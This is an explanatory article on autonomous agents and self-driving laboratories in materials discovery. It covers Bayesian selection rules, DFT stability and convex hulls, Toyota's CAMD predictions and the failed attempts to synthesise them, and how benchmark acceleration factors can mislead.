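# Autonomous agents in materials discovery: what has been claimed and what has held up

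## How an agent searches for a material

Materials discovery is the search for solids with useful properties, such as a crystal that conducts lithium ions in a battery or a powder that makes hydrogen from water in sunlight. The main record of past finds for inorganic crystals is the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of experimentally determined structures. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 200,000 entries and notes that it grows slowly. Traditionally, a chemist picks a composition, mixes and heats the ingredients, measures the product and decides what to try next. Since 2020, some research groups and companies have used software agents for some or all of this work. These are programs that use the results so far to decide which experiment or simulation to run next.

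A closed loop is a cycle of choosing, performing and interpreting experiments that runs without a person making decisions between steps. If robots perform the experiments that the agent chooses, the whole system is a self-driving laboratory. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, distinguish self-driving laboratories from high-throughput experimentation, where machines also produce data quickly but people often design every experiment or fix the list at the start. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes the same distinction and reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also form and revise hypotheses. By that standard, a self-driving laboratory can be quite narrow, because it searches a space of experiments that people have defined and doesn't need a theory about any of them.

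King traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot from 2015. In materials, the US Air Force Research Laboratory built ARES, which grows carbon nanotubes (hollow threads of carbon a few billionths of a metre wide) and chooses the conditions for its own next run. Maruyama, Waelder and Rao (2024), who work on ARES, call it the first autonomous experimentation system for materials development. *Disrupting the research process*, an article from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, quotes the hope that the system would make research "100 times faster". Chang, Nikolaev and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Closed-loop Maximization of Carbon Nanotube Growth Rate using Bayesian Optimization*, later used ARES to make the tubes grow faster. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) described a free-roaming robot that used ordinary laboratory equipment to look for better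 photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a reaction. They reported that it ran 688 experiments in eight days across ten variables and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started from.

### One turn of the loop

A campaign is one complete run of an agent on one search problem. Before it begins, people choose the goal, the candidates or ingredients the agent may use, the measure of success and the budget. The agent can't find anything outside the space these choices define. After that, each turn goes roughly as follows.

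1. The agent proposes a candidate. In a simulated search this is a crystal structure whose energy nobody has computed. In a physical one it is a recipe: which powders, in what ratio, at what temperature, for how long.
2. A computer calculates the candidate's properties, or robots make it by weighing, mixing and heating the ingredients.
3. In a physical search, an instrument measures the product and software turns the raw signal into a result, for example "about 60% of this powder is the target", the target being the compound the system set out to make.
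4. The agent adds the result to its data and refits its statistical model.
5. The agent scores the remaining candidates with the refitted model and picks the next one, or stops because it has reached the goal or spent the budget.

Much of the trouble in physical loops comes from the third step. A simulation returns a number directly, whereas a self-driving laboratory depends on a person's or program's interpretation of a measurement. If the software mistakes a familiar compound for the target, the agent records a success and uses it to choose later experiments. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that rewards itself for novelty wastes syntheses and corrupts the signal it learns from when it mistakes known compounds for new ones.

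### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can rarely test every combination of settings. Ten variables with only three settings each give 59,049 combinations, which would take the mobile robot almost two years at its pace of 86 experiments a day, and three settings per variable is a coarse grid.

Sequential learning, also called active learning, is the usual way out. The agent chooses each experiment (or each small batch, as the mobile robot did) with a statistical model that it refits as results come in. The model is a surrogate, a cheap stand-in for the real experiment. For every untested candidate it gives a predicted value and an uncertainty, which is generally small near candidates the agent has already tested and large far from them. A selection rule then turns the two numbers into a single score. One common rule is

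score = predicted value + κ × uncertainty,

where κ is a number that people set in advance. A low κ makes the agent exploit what it already believes, and a high κ makes it explore where the model is ignorant.

For example, an agent might be choosing among three untested catalyst mixtures. In this invented case, the surrogate predicts a hydrogen output of 10 ± 1 for mixture P, 8 ± 4 for Q and 5 ± 2 for R. With κ at zero, the agent picks P. With κ at one, the scores are 11, 12 and 7, so it picks Q, which has a lower predicted output than P but could turn out much higher. If Q then yields only 6, the experiment hasn't improved on the agent's best guess, but the refitted model now predicts less hydrogen from every mixture that resembles Q, and the agent will probably test P next.

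An agent that only exploits tends to settle on the first decent region it finds, while one that only explores uses up its budget mapping regions of no interest. No setting of κ suits every problem. Some rules weigh more than two things. *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026) describes one that balances the current best estimate, its uncertainty and how far a candidate differs from those already explored. When the aim is to find the best value and the surrogate is a probabilistic model of this sort, the procedure is called Bayesian optimisation. All of these methods assume that similar candidates behave similarly. Where a small change of recipe produces a different crystal, the surrogate may give the agent wrong predictions with fairly low uncertainty.

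### Energy above the hull

Many searches begin with a computer calculation of whether a proposed crystal would be stable or decompose into other substances. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical approximation for computing a crystal's energy, calculates the energy of a specific arrangement of atoms from the density of their electrons.

That energy means little by itself, so researchers first compare it with the energy of the pure elements. A compound's formation energy is its total energy minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, usually divided by the number of atoms. A negative value means the compound won't separate into its elements. It may still separate into other compounds, so its stability depends on how its energy compares with theirs. *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids* (Bartel, 2022)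 works through an example with two imaginary elements, A and X, to which we can add some numbers.

Say that the compound AX has a formation energy of −0.90 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and that an agent proposes A₂X, for which DFT gives −0.55. The pure elements sit at zero by definition. Three atoms of A₂X could rearrange themselves into one atom of pure A and one unit of AX, which has two atoms. The average energy of that mixture is

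(1 × 0 + 2 × (−0.90)) / 3 = −0.60 eV per atom.

The mixture is lower in energy than A₂X by 0.05 eV per atom. This difference is called the compound's energy above the hull because it is the height of A₂X above the convex hull on a graph of formation energy against composition. The hull is the line joining the compounds for which no mixture with the same overall composition has a lower energy. These compounds have an energy above the hull of zero, and the theory predicts them to be stable.

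The two comparisons often give different results. Bartel counted 85,014 compounds in the Materials Project, an open database of DFT calculations, taking only the lowest-energy structure at each composition. About 55% had a negative formation energy but were unstable against some mixture of competing phases.

Energy above the hull is also an unusual quantity for an agent to learn because it can change even when the compound's own energy does not. Suppose a later calculation puts A₃X at −0.60 eV per atom. The best competing mixture for A₂X is now A₃X plus AX, at −0.70, so A₂X moves from 0.05 to 0.15 eV per atom above the hull. *Probabilistic Prediction of Material Stability* (Novick, Cai and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with an algorithm that picks whichever calculations most reduce uncertainty about the whole hull, and so concentrates on compositions on or near it.

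According to Bartel's review, DFT's average error against experiment is 0.034 eV per atom when a compound competes only with other compounds, the most common case, because errors in similar solids largely cancel. When a pure element is among the competitors, as in the first version of the A₂X example, the average error is 0.090 eV per atom with a standard form of DFT and 0.073 with a more elaborate one. Both errors are larger than 0.05, so the calculation cannot reliably settle whether A₂X is stable.

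A surrogate trained on DFT results adds its own error to this. In one test that Bartel recounts, researchers withheld 267 lithium manganese oxides from the training of six models that used only chemical formulas, then checked how many of the nine stable ones each model identified. None identified more than three. A model that also used crystal structures identified five and wrongly labelled six others as stable, but its inputs were structures that DFT had already optimised, which a real search would lack. These models date from before 2022, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The difficulty is general, because formation energies span several eV while the differences that decide stability are often a few hundredths of an eV.

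*Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, the Materials Project's guide to the method, describes hulls at absolute zero and zero pressure, and cautions that real phase diagrams will differ. This is a further limitation because chemists make most ceramics in furnaces, far above absolute zero.

### Two salts, and what X-rays can tell apart

Table salt (sodium chloride, NaCl) and potassium chloride (KCl) have the same crystal structure, a cubic grid in which metal and chloride ions alternate. When heated together, they can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium share the metal sites at random. Chemists call this a solid solution and write it Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x can be any value between 0 and 1. The random sharing of sites is called compositional disorder, and it leaves the grid itself regular.

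Powder X-ray diffraction (XRD) is the usual way to identify the crystals in a powder. X-rays of a single wavelength scatter from the regular layers of atoms and reinforce one another at particular angles, giving a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, the block that repeats through the crystal. Their heights depend on which atoms the cell contains and where they are.

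With a common copper X-ray source, the strongest peak falls at about 31.7° for sodium chloride and 28.3° for potassium chloride. A powder containing separate grains of the two salts shows both peaks. A half-and-half solid solution shows one peak near 29.9°, because its unit cell has an edge of about 5.97 ångströms, midway between 5.64 for the sodium salt and 6.29 for the potassium salt. (Crystallographers call this rule of thumb Vegard's law and use it in reverse to estimate composition from peak positions.) A hypothetical ordered compound, NaKCl₂, would have sodium and potassium in alternating layers. This order would lower the crystal's symmetry and should produce additional peaks that neither the separate salts nor the solid solution would show. If those peaks are missing, the claim to have made the ordered compound is doubtful.

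This works for sodium and potassium because X-rays scatter from electrons, and a potassium ion has 18 electrons while a sodium ion has 10. For neighbours in the periodic table, such as tin and antimony, the extra peaks can be too faint to see. XRD may then be unable to tell the ordered compound from the disordered one, however good the instrument.

The next stage of the analysis is Rietveld refinement. The analyst, or a program, proposes a list of crystal structures, calculates their combined diffraction pattern, and adjusts cell sizes, peak shapes, site occupancies and proportions until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A good fit shows that the proposed structures could account for the data, and it gives an estimate of how much of each is present. It doesn't show that they are the right structures, because the method tests only the structures on the list,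 and different structures can give the same pattern when three-dimensional information is reduced to one axis. A less symmetrical model will also often fit a little better simply because it has more adjustable numbers. Leeman and colleagues recommend keeping the more symmetrical model when the two fit about equally well, and in 2024 they judged automated Rietveld analysis to be not yet reliable.

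Disorder is harder to handle in DFT than in diffraction. A crystallographer can record a site as half sodium and half potassium. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) explains that DFT needs a definite atom at every site, so each calculation has to use a particular arrangement. A block of the half-and-half salt with 32 metal sites has about 600 million arrangements, before accounting for symmetry. One approximation replaces the two metals with a fictitious average atom, which takes little computation but loses all local detail. Another uses a single block chosen to imitate randomness. A third fits a simple energy formula to a sample of arrangements and then averages over many more. Large automated searches have mostly worked with ordered crystals.

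Leaving disorder out biases the predictions towards ordered structures. Random mixing raises a crystal's entropy, which favours the mixed state at high temperature. Bartel puts the effect at up to 0.06 meV per atom per kelvin for an even two-way mix. At 1,000 kelvin that comes to 0.06 eV for each atom on a shared site, or 0.03 eV per atom averaged over the whole salt, where only the metals mix. This is as large as many of the energy differences that decide whether a search accepts a compound, and a calculation at absolute zero omits it. Disorder is also common. *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* reports that nearly half of the experimentally verified structures in the ICSD have some.

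### Five claims in one word

A group that announces its agent has discovered materials can mean at least five different things by "discovered", and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to make is that a compound is predicted to be stable, meaning that a calculation, or a model trained on calculations, puts it on or near the hull. The cutoff for "near" is a convention. *SymADiT* (2026), which presents a program for generating crystal structures, counts anything on or below the hull as stable and anything up to 0.1 eV per atom above it as metastable, meaning that it might persist although something else has lower energy. By this standard, A₂X would count as metastable in the first version of the example but not once A₃X was found. The prediction is useful for deciding what to try but is a poor guide to what can be made. Chemists have synthesised many thousands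 of compounds that DFT places above the hull, and some that it places on the hull have proved extremely hard to produce. The hull doesn't account for reaction speeds or intermediate products, which matter in a furnace.

Leeman and colleagues ask for more than a match between the predicted and measured diffraction patterns before accepting that a sample contains the claimed compound. Researchers trying to make XYZ from three elements should also check whether XY, XZ, YZ, another known compound or the unreacted ingredients would explain the data. If they would, there is no need to suppose that XYZ formed. Elemental analysis is of limited help because it usually gives only the average composition of a mixed powder, so the proof depends largely on having a nearly pure sample.

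Whether a material counts as new depends on which known materials it is compared with. A program that searches for NaKCl₂ in a database of ordered crystals may find nothing and label it new, although the disordered salt has long been known. Yamazaki and colleagues call the ordered structure a child of its disordered parent, and argue that novelty checks should cover the parents too. Leeman and colleagues, who examined the products of A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Berkeley, report that as of 2024 the Materials Project held no compositionally disordered compounds. They add that many known compounds are missing even from the ICSD. Some cases have no clear answer. A crystallographer and a chip maker would disagree about whether silicon with a trace of another element is a different material from pure silicon. But if a product differs from a known material only in the order of its atoms, anyone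 who claims it is new has to show that order.

A material's usefulness doesn't depend on whether it is new. The mobile robotic chemist improved a catalyst mixture without finding a new crystal, and many new crystals have no known use. Showing that a material is useful requires measuring the relevant property and making a sensible comparison. The robot's best mixture was six times as active as the starting mixtures, which is a real improvement, but this doesn't show how it compared with the best catalyst available at the time.

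Claims of faster discovery mix two effects. Robots shorten the time each experiment takes and can work through the night. An agent, if it chooses well, reduces the number of experiments needed. A count such as 688 experiments in eight days is evidence of the first effect only, because a robot choosing at random could have kept the same pace. To test the second, researchers can run another strategy on the same problem and calculate an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments that strategy needs to reach a goal divided by the number the agent needs. This factor depends heavily on the strategy used for comparison. An agent that easily beats random choice may do no better than an experienced chemist or a simple plan written before the first experiment.

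## CAMD, Toyota's agent that searches by simulation

Computational Autonomy for Materials Discovery (CAMD) searches for stable crystals, using DFT calculations as its experiments. Its developers, most of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute in California, released the software as open source. In *Autonomous intelligent agents for accelerated materials discovery*, Montoya, Winther and colleagues (2020) reported that it had found 383 new stable or nearly stable materials in 16 campaigns "with no intervention by the researchers". All 383 are computed crystal structures, and the study involved no laboratory work.

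### The four parts

A campaign starts when a person enters a list of elements, such as calcium, bismuth and phosphorus. CAMD's first part, the candidate generator, writes out formulas with small whole-number ratios, usually with up to four atoms of each element. If the list includes oxygen, sulfur, nitrogen or a halogen, it keeps only the formulas in which the elements' usual charges cancel. It then fits each formula into prototypes, which are the crystal structures of known compounds with the elements taken out. Strontium titanate (SrTiO₃), for instance, supplies a cubic prototype that could hold calcium, ruthenium and oxygen instead. The library has 8,050 prototypes, drawn from about 32,000 ICSD entries. Relying on known structures keeps the search fast, but CAMD can't propose an arrangement of atoms that hasn't already been seen in another compound.

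The second part, the agent, starts from about 36,000 known compounds whose energies are in the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), a public collection of DFT results. It describes each crystal with 273 numbers based on its composition and the surroundings of each atom, and trains a surrogate to predict formation energy from these numbers. It then draws a hull through the known and predicted energies and requests DFT calculations for the candidates predicted to be most stable.

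Those calculations run on rented Amazon servers. The system abandons any calculation that has not finished after eight hours on 16 processors, so the agent often receives only some of the results it requested. An analyser then adds the new energies to the old ones, recomputes the hull and counts the structures within the stability threshold. After the campaign, another check removes duplicates, because different starting structures often relax into the same crystal.

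### Replaying searches with known answers

The agent works the same way whether its results come from a new calculation or a stored one, so Montoya and colleagues could compare designs without running new calculations. They hid DFT results already in OQMD, let each agent request them in batches of 50, and measured how quickly it found the stable compounds. The main test used 1,628 hypothetical compounds of iron with one other element, of which about 220 lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull.

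| Agent | Surrogate's average error (eV per atom) | Result on the iron compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | Needs the whole list to find every stable compound |
| Greedy: always takes the best prediction from a neural network | 0.095 | Finds about two-thirds in 500 requests, then slows |
| The same, with 10% random picks | 0.095 | Equally fast, with no notable slowdown until the list runs out |
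| The same, with 50% random picks | 0.095 | Slower |
| Greedy, with a boosted network | 0.077 | Faster, but stalls at about two-thirds |
| Boosted network, with credit for uncertainty | 0.077 | Equally fast, and stalls only when about 20 remain |
| Gaussian process trained on a reduced data set, with credit for uncertainty | 0.110 | About as good as the boosted greedy agent, and also stalls early |
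| Approximate Gaussian process trained on all the data, with credit for uncertainty | 0.130–0.140 | Relatively poor |
| Committee of networks, with credit for uncertainty | – | No better than the greedy agent |

A random search finds stable compounds in proportion to how much of the list it has covered, so 500 requests would find about 68 of the 220. The plain greedy agent found roughly 147 with the same number of requests. A random search would need nearly 1,100 requests to match that, so the agent's acceleration factor is a little over two.

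Montoya and colleagues considered random choice too easy to beat, so they added "one-shot" agents, which train on the same starting data but use their whole simulation budget at once and so can't learn from the results. The greedy agent also outperformed its one-shot equivalents, which is better evidence that feedback helps. The study didn't compare any agent with a chemist.

A more accurate surrogate did not necessarily make a better agent. Boosting trains a series of models, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Boosting reduced the surrogate's average error, but the boosted greedy agent got stuck with about a third of the stable compounds still to find. Its predicted energies were skewed towards low values, and it kept choosing candidates in the range where it was already accurate. It therefore learned little about the rest, and its average error on the remaining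 candidates grew during the campaign.

The remedy was a selection rule like the one in the catalyst example, with the sign reversed because lower energy is better. The agent subtracts half the uncertainty from each predicted energy, so it ranks a candidate predicted at −0.50 ± 0.20 eV per atom as if the prediction were −0.60. It estimates the uncertainty from how much the boosted models' predictions differ. This agent performed best in the test, and Montoya and colleagues went on to use it after adding a rule that discourages near-identical requests. Its average error of 0.077 eV is still large compared with a threshold of 0.1 eV, and they identify the accuracy of the energy model as the main limit on all their agents.

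The ranking held up reasonably well on a separate list of 2,023 hypothetical binary oxides, 145 of them near the hull. It also held when the iron search was repeated from different random starting data, with at least eight runs for each of the main agents.

*Agents for sequential learning using multiple-fidelity data* (Palizhati, Torrisi and colleagues, 2022) later added agents that combine readily computed DFT results with scarcer laboratory ones. The paper tested them by replaying a search for compounds that absorb sunlight well, using 3,960 compounds with known measurements. One agent needed 640 experimental results to find half of the suitable compounds when it had the DFT data, and 800 when it didn't, an acceleration factor of 1.25.

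### Sixteen live campaigns

For the live test, people chose ten two-element and six three-element systems. They also fixed the prototypes, the rules for writing formulas, a limit of 20 atoms per structure, the DFT settings, the agent's design and the threshold for success. The agent could make ten requests per round for up to 22 rounds. After the first five rounds, a campaign would end early if three rounds in a row produced nothing new or if the agent had used up a quarter of its candidates. "No intervention" fairly describes each campaign once it began, since the agent chose every calculation, but people had already decided where to look and what would count as success.

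Across the 16 campaigns, the agents requested a total of 2,033 calculations and received 1,619 results. Of these, 538 structures met the threshold, and removing duplicates and structures that had relaxed into known compounds left 383. The yield varied widely. Alloys of aluminium, scandium and titanium gave 90 structures and nickel sulfides gave 66, while hafnium, potassium and sulfur gave four from only 23 completed calculations.

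"Stable or nearly stable" meant within 0.2 eV per atom of the hull, twice the threshold in the replay tests. Only 13 of the 383 were on the hull, and 153 were within 0.1 eV of it. The other 230, or 60%, wouldn't have counted as finds in the replays. They are also farther from the hull than DFT's average error, so the calculation predicts fairly clearly that some other mixture has lower energy. Chemists might still be able to make some of them, but that possibility is a weaker claim than the word "stable" suggests.

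The calculations also left out entropy, which Montoya and colleagues say may be important, particularly in alloys. Almost a third of the 383 came from the aluminium–scandium–titanium and iron–vanadium systems, and different metals may well share sites at random in alloys like these.

A structure counted as "new" if it matched no experimental entry in OQMD. A crystal already proposed by calculation could therefore still count as new, although only nine of the 383 appeared in the Materials Project. The check was presumably also weak for disordered materials.

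The paper reports no live runs of a random or one-shot agent on the same 16 systems. On average, about 22% of the calculations produced a unique structure within the threshold, so the search was productive, but the evidence for how many calculations the agent saved comes from the replays.

### From 383 structures to 96,640

Toyota kept the system running for two more years. Ye, Lei and colleagues (2022) released the combined results in *Novel inorganic crystal structures predicted using autonomous simulation agents*. The dataset contains 96,640 computed structures from 1,457 chemical systems, chosen from more than 3.3 million candidates. Of the computed structures, 26,826 were within 0.2 eV per atom of the hull. They counted the 894 within 0.001 eV per atom as stable.

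Nearly three-quarters of the calculations were on structures that missed even the looser threshold. This may be partly because no campaign used results from earlier campaigns in other chemical systems. Ye and colleagues showed that the same type of surrogate became steadily more accurate when they trained it on the growing collection, so sharing results between campaigns would probably have helped.

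The agents also proposed 314 structures that matched entries in the Materials Project and 22 that matched another open database. Ye and colleagues left these out of their totals. Some were real compounds missing from CAMD's starting data, such as Na₂NiO₂, which other researchers had already demonstrated as a battery additive. This is modest evidence for the method, because it shows that the search can find real compounds it was not given.

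On an undated web page, the Toyota Research Institute credits CAMD with "roughly 30,000 new compounds that are likely synthesizable". That number is close to the count of compounds within 0.2 eV of the hull, a limit too loose to support the word "likely". The institute also concedes on the page that physical verification "remains slow".

The list of 894 stable structures has since shrunk as well. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026), An, Zhu and colleagues, including Montoya, first set aside 142 compounds containing rare-earth elements, for which DFT is less reliable, and two with overlapping atoms. Among the remaining 750, they found 72 duplicates and 75 structures already in the Materials Project, 59 of them experimental, which left 603. When they redrew the hulls with a fuller set of competing compounds, only 298 were still within 0.001 eV of the hull.

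Vanadium bromide, VBr₅, for example, is on the hull when compared only with the vanadium bromides in the Materials Project. But CAMD also proposed VBr₄ and a new form of VBr₃, and including them puts VBr₅ 0.029 eV per atom above the hull, just as including A₃X put A₂X above it in the invented example.

An and colleagues then simulated the vibrations of the 298 crystals and their behaviour when heated, and 166 passed both tests. Calculations with a more accurate form of DFT reduced these to 109, of which they recommend 25 as targets for synthesis. This is a much stricter filter than the one that produced the 383. None of the 603 structures was more than 0.164 eV per atom above the redrawn hulls, so all of them would still have counted as discoveries under the 2020 threshold.

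### Twelve targets in the furnace

Montoya and others also tried to synthesize some of the materials CAMD had predicted, working with the materials consultancy Lucideon and with microscopists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They chose ternary oxides, which combine oxygen with two other elements. The preprint, *Computer-assisted discovery and rational synthesis of ternary oxides* (2023), described the work as "one of the first end-to-end attempts" at computer-aided discovery and synthesis of inorganic crystals. Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024) dropped "one of the first" from the journal version and retitled it *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide highlights capability gaps*.

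CAMD had searched 192 ternary-oxide systems, and people picked six of them, considering how many stable or nearly stable compounds CAMD predicted in each, as well as safety and possible uses. They rejected calcium–cadmium because it is toxic and two vanadium systems because chemists had already explored them thoroughly. They included calcium–palladium because palladium is a common catalyst, although CAMD's predictions for that system were not especially favourable. From each system they took two compositions that CAMD had placed on the hull, for a total of twelve targets.

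The team milled oxides or carbonates together in the right proportions and heated each powder in air, taking XRD patterns as it warmed. This let them detect compounds that exist only over part of the temperature range. They followed up with longer heat treatments, in some cases using ingredients suggested by Piro, a Toyota program that ranks possible recipes.

| Elements combined with oxygen | Targets | What the first heating produced |
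|---|---|---|
| Calcium, silver | CaAg₃O₄, Ca₃AgO₄ | Silver, silver oxide, calcium oxide |
| Lithium, silver | LiAg₃O₄, LiAgO₂ | Silver, silver oxide |
| Calcium, palladium | Ca(PdO₂)₃, CaPdO₃ | Known CaPd₃O₄, palladium, calcium oxide |
| Magnesium, ruthenium | Mg(RuO₃)₂, MgRuO₄ | Magnesium oxide |
| Calcium, ruthenium | CaRuO₄, Ca₃RuO₆ | Known CaRuO₃, calcium oxide, two unidentified phases |
| Lithium, ruthenium | Li₄RuO₅, Li₅RuO₅ | Known Li₂RuO₃, ruthenium |

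None of the twelve targets formed. The only sign of anything new came from calcium and ruthenium, where two sets of X-ray peaks matched no known compound.

The team isolated one of these phases, which forms in a narrow window around 550 °C and turns into ordinary CaRuO₃ when heated more strongly. In Rietveld refinement, the known structures of CaRuO₃ fitted its diffraction pattern better than CAMD's predicted structures did, once the analysts let the unit cell stretch by a little over 2%. Electron microscopy gave about 1.6 calcium atoms for each ruthenium atom, compared with one in CaRuO₃. The product therefore seems to be a calcium-rich, defective relative of a known compound. The other phase appears between about 800 and 1,100 °C, and the team could neither purify it nor determine its structure.

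It is not entirely settled whether the isolated phase is a new material. A firm identification needs a nearly pure sample, but this one also contained calcium oxide and possibly a calcium-rich ruthenate that other researchers had already reported. The team also couldn't say where the extra calcium sits in the crystal. However, the sample's magnetism differs from that of CaRuO₃. Its magnetisation began to depend on how the researchers had cooled it at a temperature of 165 kelvin, compared with 90 kelvin in a CaRuO₃ control, and the effect was much larger. It seems reasonable to credit the study with one probable new phase and one unexplained observation.

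Montoya and colleagues don't think the furnace explains why the targets were missing. Known ternary oxides formed in three of the systems during the first heating and in a fourth later, so those powders had enough energy to react. The other two systems have no ternary oxides in the ICSD, so the same check wasn't possible for them.

The team first discusses a chemical explanation. Many of the targets needed a metal to take on an unusual charge, such as ruthenium at +6 in CaRuO₄, compared with +4 in CaRuO₃. Oxides of precious metals also tend to break down when heated, and silver oxide does so at 200 to 300 °C. The team tried pure oxygen to counteract this, but many of the targets would have needed oxygen pressures several orders of magnitude higher. CAMD's hull does not account for these conditions. The predictions may also have been wrong, given DFT's margin of error.

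According to the paper, CAMD has three limitations. It gives a chemist a crystal structure but little guidance on whether and how to make it. Its predictions don't account for the temperature and atmosphere of a real furnace. It also can't generate the disordered and defective crystals that often form in practice, such as the calcium ruthenate.

The paper is not quite consistent about whether AI helped. The discussion credits CAMD with pointing the team to a promising region and helping it reach a new material sooner. The introduction says that AI "has not yet truly accelerated" the process compared with an ordinary discovery effort. The introduction's more cautious claim is better supported, because no comparison group of chemists picked six oxide systems without CAMD. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, reports that the screening cost about $2.50 per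 compound identified, excluding computing equipment. A faster search would save little at that price, since the slow step was in the laboratory.

Other groups have had mixed results with the same kind of test. Dai, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Design-Test-Make-Analyze Paradigm for Inorganic Crystals*, also worked on ternary oxides and, according to Dairaghi, obtained two new crystals. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or close to it. Three formed previously unreported ordered compounds that at least one database had placed on the hull, and ten formed disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

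Di Gianluca and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which chemists made 15 of the 16 compounds they attempted. All 15 were previously unreported and had the predicted structure. The study covered a single family of three-element compounds, and Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that it may have succeeded because chemists already had good intuitions about which members of that family would be stable.

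## Tests of whether agents save experiments

When Montoya and colleagues replayed old calculations, CAMD's greedy agent found stable compounds by requesting less than half as many calculations as random choice. The same test takes more work in a laboratory because researchers have to repeat the search without the agent, and they may learn little about the material from the second search. Most groups therefore replay old measurements or don't make the comparison.

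### Two ways to keep score

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, review the tests that exist. They use two measures, the acceleration factor (AF) and the enhancement factor (EF):

AF(y) = n_ref / n_agent

EF(n) = y_agent / y_ref

The AF compares how many experiments the agent and the reference strategy need to reach a chosen performance y. In the EF, y_agent and y_ref are the best results each has found after n experiments. A factor below one means that the agent did worse.

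EF and AF can differ widely for the same search. Ada, a self-driving laboratory, makes thin palladium films and looks for ones that conduct well and need little heat to produce. In a simulated campaign based on its measurements, the agent's combined score for the two goals was twice that of random choice after 25 experiments, an EF of 2. Random choice needed 10,000 experiments to match the agent's score after 100, an AF of 100.

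The AF grows so large because random choice finds good results quickly and excellent ones very slowly. Let F(y) be the share of all candidates that perform worse than y. The chance that n random experiments all fall short of y is F(y)ⁿ, so the typical best result is the one for which

F(y)ⁿ = 1/2.

Ten random experiments have an even chance of including a candidate from the top 7%. An even chance at the top 1% takes 69 experiments, and at the top 0.1% it takes 693. Groups that set harder goals will therefore tend to report a larger AF, even with the same agent. The AF also depends on when the campaign stops. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, it kept rising until the agent found the best point.

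The search space limits the EF that any agent can reach. Against random choice, the EF can't exceed the best value in the space divided by the median value, a ratio that Adesiji and colleagues call the contrast. If the best candidate is only 1.3 times as good as a typical one, no agent can score above 1.3. The EF also changes with the zero point of the scale. If an agent finds a polymer that melts at 200 °C and random choice finds one that melts at 100 °C, the EF is 2 in degrees Celsius but about 1.27 in kelvin.

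For these reasons, neither number carries over well from one problem to another. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the first experiments in a search for better thin films, and presents its factors as describing a single campaign.

### What the published factors look like

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% of them measured performance against another strategy. The review lists 33 acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Groups chose whether to publish these comparisons and were probably less likely to publish disappointing ones, so the median may overstate the typical agent's performance.

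Only seven of the 33 results come from physical experiments with both strategies. Another 19 come from replays of stored measurements, and the other seven come from simulations. Replays can be repeated many times because they need no new measurements, but the agent can only choose experiments that somebody has already done.

The sixfold figure comes from a list that mixes several reference strategies, although the review's conclusion describes the figure as a comparison with random sampling. Grouping the list by strategy gives quite different medians.

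| Reference strategy | Number of AFs | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 2–100 | 5 |
| A plan fixed in advance (a grid or an evenly spread sample) | 6 | 2.5–61 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4–20 | 6.5 |
| Comparisons involving people | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Some of these groups are tiny and several entries share a study, but the pattern is still a reason for caution about large factors. The fixed plans are not obviously a worse way to search than random choice, so their high median is probably due in large part to how people count experiments.

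Smart Dope is a self-driving laboratory for quantum dots, which are light-emitting crystals a few billionths of a metre across. Its makers first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine variables. The best dots emitted 151 photons for every 100 they absorbed (one energetic photon can produce two weaker ones). The agent then reached 158 within four turns of the loop. The review gives an AF of 37.5, which is 150 divided by four. But the agent had trained on those 150 experiments, so the whole search took more than 150. The result shows that the agent used its data well, but gives little information about how many experiments it saved.

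An agent's AF against a grid also depends on the goal and the grid's spacing. One laboratory tested the toughness of small barrel-shaped structures on a grid of 600 designs, testing each three times. Its agent has an AF of 18 if the goal is to match the best design on the grid, and 56 if the goal is to match the agent's own best design within a time limit. Halving the spacing in four dimensions multiplies the number of designs by about 16 but may add hardly any better ones, so an agent can look almost arbitrarily good against a fine enough grid.

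An agent's advantage over random choice should also grow with the number of variables. If a good result requires every variable to be in the right tenth of its range, random choice succeeds on average once in ten tries with one variable and once in 10,000 with four. An agent can learn something about all four from each experiment. Adesiji and colleagues report that the AF tends to rise with the number of variables, but with wide scatter. The 13 entries for four variables range from 1.4 to 100, while the two for ten variables are 8 and 15.

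The enhancement factor (EF) rises early in a campaign, peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines as random choice catches up. In a ten-variable search like the mobile robotic chemist's, the peak would come between 100 and 200 experiments, and that robot ran 688. The height of the peak varies widely, mainly because researchers calculate the EF in two ways. Those who compare the best property values get between 1 and 2, while those who count the good materials each strategy has found get as much as 23.

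Adesiji and colleagues also simulated searches with two variables to see what makes a problem hard. The agent needed more experiments when the good region was narrower, and noisy measurements slowed it most in those cases.

### Replaying 8,484 catalysts

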